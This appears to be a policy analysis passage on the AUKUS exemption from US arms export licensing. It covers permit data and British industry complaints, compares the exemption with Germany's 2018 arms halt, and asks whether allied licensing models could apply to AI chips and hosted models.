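Earlier exemptions had been narrower. Treaties with Britain and Australia that took effect in 2012 and 2013 exempted some exports to approved users from licensing. Canada had a much older exemption, but in April 1999 the State Department removed several kinds of equipment from it, citing unauthorised exports. Canada agreed that October to tighten its controls, and in 2001 the department widened the exemption again.

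Under US law, the president may normally exempt a country from arms licensing only if its export controls are "at least comparable" to American ones. In the defence act for fiscal year 2024, Congress required the president to exempt Australia and Britain once they met a similar test. The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that both countries had met it, and the exemption began on 1 September.

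Australia had to change its law to qualify for the exemption. The change created three criminal offences, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* (2024). An Australian company or university now needs a permit to share certain military or dual-use technology with some foreigners inside Australia, to re-export certain Australian goods from one foreign country to another, or to provide certain defence services abroad. The first two controls resemble American rules that other allies have resented. Britain eased its own controls with a general licence, described in the UK Government's *Update on AUKUS and publication of new open general licence* (2024).

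### Who can trade without a licence

The current conditions are in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final version of the exemption:

- The transfer must take place within the three countries. Contractors who support their armed forces elsewhere have a separate exemption.
- Each party must be an American person or company registered with the department, a national government body of one of the three countries, or an Australian or British "Authorised User".
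- The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.
- The value must stay below the level at which the department has to notify Congress. Congress removed the duty to notify for exempt transfers in its defence act for 2026, but the department's rule, published days later, still contains the limit.

Authorised Users are vetted by their own government and the State Department. Britain looks particularly at the risk of diversion, and requires freight companies and suppliers of raw materials to become Authorised Users if they handle the American items, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2024). The ministry began with companies that already belonged to the older treaty scheme. By December 2025, more than 700 Australian and British entities had become Authorised Users.

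The American excluded list includes much missile technology, some classified equipment, and some technical data on submersible vessels. One commenter warned that excluding the vessel data would disrupt both strands of AUKUS, but the department kept the entry to protect critical technology. The department reviews the list every year for the first five years. Australia and Britain have their own lists, so a company may have to check the same item against more than one list.

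The department must decide on licences for excluded items within 45 days, or within 30 days if the export falls under a government agreement. In a three-month sample, it took an average of 16.6 days. That is just over a quarter of BIS's 2025 average for dual-use goods, though BIS's average included cases involving China.

The United States still controls an item after an exempt delivery. A British company needs the State Department's permission to send the item on to Norway, a NATO ally. The same restriction applies to items that Authorised Users make from exempt American data.

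### Licences saved and licences still issued

According to The Nightly's *AUKUS*, officials promised at the launch that Australia would scrap about 900 export permits a year, worth A$5 billion, and that more than 70% of American defence exports to Australia would need no licence.

The exemption covered A$25 million of Australian exports in its first six months, according to Marles and Conroy's *Australian defence industry reaping the benefits of AUKUS trade reforms*. The Australian Department of Defence's *Hear from the Regulator* (2025) reported that by 1 October 2025, after 13 months, the total was more than A$150 million in over 1,200 transfers. That is about 3% of the A$5 billion forecast, but the comparison is harsh because permit values are exporters' unverified estimates for the permit's whole life, and many exporters never ship the full amount.

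Permit counts are a better guide. The figures below come from the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary report* (2025) and *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026). The exemption began two months into the earlier year, so the table understates the change.

| Australian permits by destination | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, military items | 272 | 213 |
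| United States, dual-use items | 109 | 48 |
| Britain, military items | 103 | 120 |
| Britain, dual-use items | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 512 | 409 |

Permits for the United States fell by almost a third, while those for Britain rose. The sharpest change came at the start, when North America's share of Australian permits dropped from 27% in the quarter the exemption began to 11% in the next. It has since recovered to 20% in the quarter to June 2026. The exemption has clearly replaced some permits, but Australia still issues hundreds a year for its two closest defence partners.

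Companies may be applying for licences they don't need. The State Department checked applications for Australia and Britain against its excluded list and found that the list would have ruled out the AUKUS exemption for only 18% of them. Some of the rest would have failed another condition, such as the requirement that recipients be Authorised Users. Still, in February 2026 American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026).

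A cautious exporter has a good reason to apply for a licence even when the exemption is available, because the government then checks the item and the buyer. Under the exemption, the company makes that judgement itself and breaks the law if it is wrong. The State Department refused to let companies interpret parts of the missile rules for themselves because a mistake in a licence application carries less risk than a mistake under the exemption. The exemption can also save little time, since Australia assessed 83% of its routine applications within 15 days in the year to June 2026.

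British industry has been the most disappointed. Fred Thomas, a member of the House of Commons Defence Committee, said companies were telling MPs that "we still cannot really do anything", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025). Vetting was part of the problem, and in 2025 ministers told Parliament that they had approved 98 British entities and were still processing 171, Airforce Technology reported. In April 2026 the committee concluded that Pillar Two had to restore its credibility and produce tangible results, according to Wired-Gov. Exports were only one of its concerns, because companies also need projects to work on.

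### The six questions

| Question | Germany's halt, 2018 | AUKUS exemption, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Germany acted within weeks of the murder. | The three governments published their plans four months ahead. |
| Criteria | Maas tied future decisions to the war in Yemen but set no test. | The US published who qualifies and what it excludes. Vetting still involves judgement. |
| Time | The wait depended on the war, not on a licensing deadline. | Exempt transfers need no decision. Excluded items have a limit of 30 or 45 days. |
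| Reasons | Germany gave its reasons publicly. | The State Department answered public comments and explained why it rejected some. |
| Existing contracts | The halt disrupted contracts that British companies had already signed. | Companies can still use licences, so contracts that rely on them are safe. |
| Reversal | Germany approved some equipment after nearly four years and accepted new jet sales after more than five. | The US has not reversed it, and Congress has loosened it further. |

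Germany explained its refusals better than BIS explained itself to Portugal or METI to South Korea, but British companies such as BAE could not act on the explanation because they had no power to end the war in Yemen that prompted the refusals.

### What AI chips and models have in common with weapons

AI licensing already resembles arms licensing. A product with one controlled part is itself controlled, and being politically useful can help a country gain access, as it did for the UAE. The AI Overwatch Act would also give Congress power over chip exports similar to its power over large arms sales.

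After a sale, a buyer's dependence on the supplier's country varies by product. Chipmaking machines create dependence much as jets do, delivered chips create less, and hosted models create the most. An air force can fly for months on stored spare parts, whereas users of Fable 5 lost access the same evening.

Most buyers of chips and models are private companies, which are less able than governments to wait for a licence. A defence ministry can spend years on an order, and its country's foreign minister can complain about a delay, while a data-centre company has lenders to repay. The chips it planned to buy may also be a generation old by the time a licence arrives.

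Governments also have different reasons for refusing chips and arms to allies. Washington worries that allies' chips will be diverted, not that the allies will misuse them. Governments can deal with diversion through inspections, security standards and lists of approved buyers, but such measures cannot settle whether to arm a country at war. Predictable licensing between allies should therefore be easier to arrange for AI chips than for weapons, as long as diversion is the real concern.

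Bargaining power is another difference. France and Germany each made parts that the other needed, so both gained from limiting their vetoes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could seek a similar exchange with Washington over the chip supply chain. Poland and Portugal have little to withhold, and no ally yet has a model that Americans could not do without. Australia and Britain also had less bargaining power than France, and they got their exemption by matching American controls and letting American officials vet their companies. Congress wrote the exemption into law, so the State Department cannot drop it on its own.

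An exemption like the one under AUKUS would suit large chip buyers, because there are a few hundred data-centre operators, about as many organisations as the three governments have already vetted. The same approach could work for Mythos, which is already limited to vetted organisations, but Fable has far too many users to vet.
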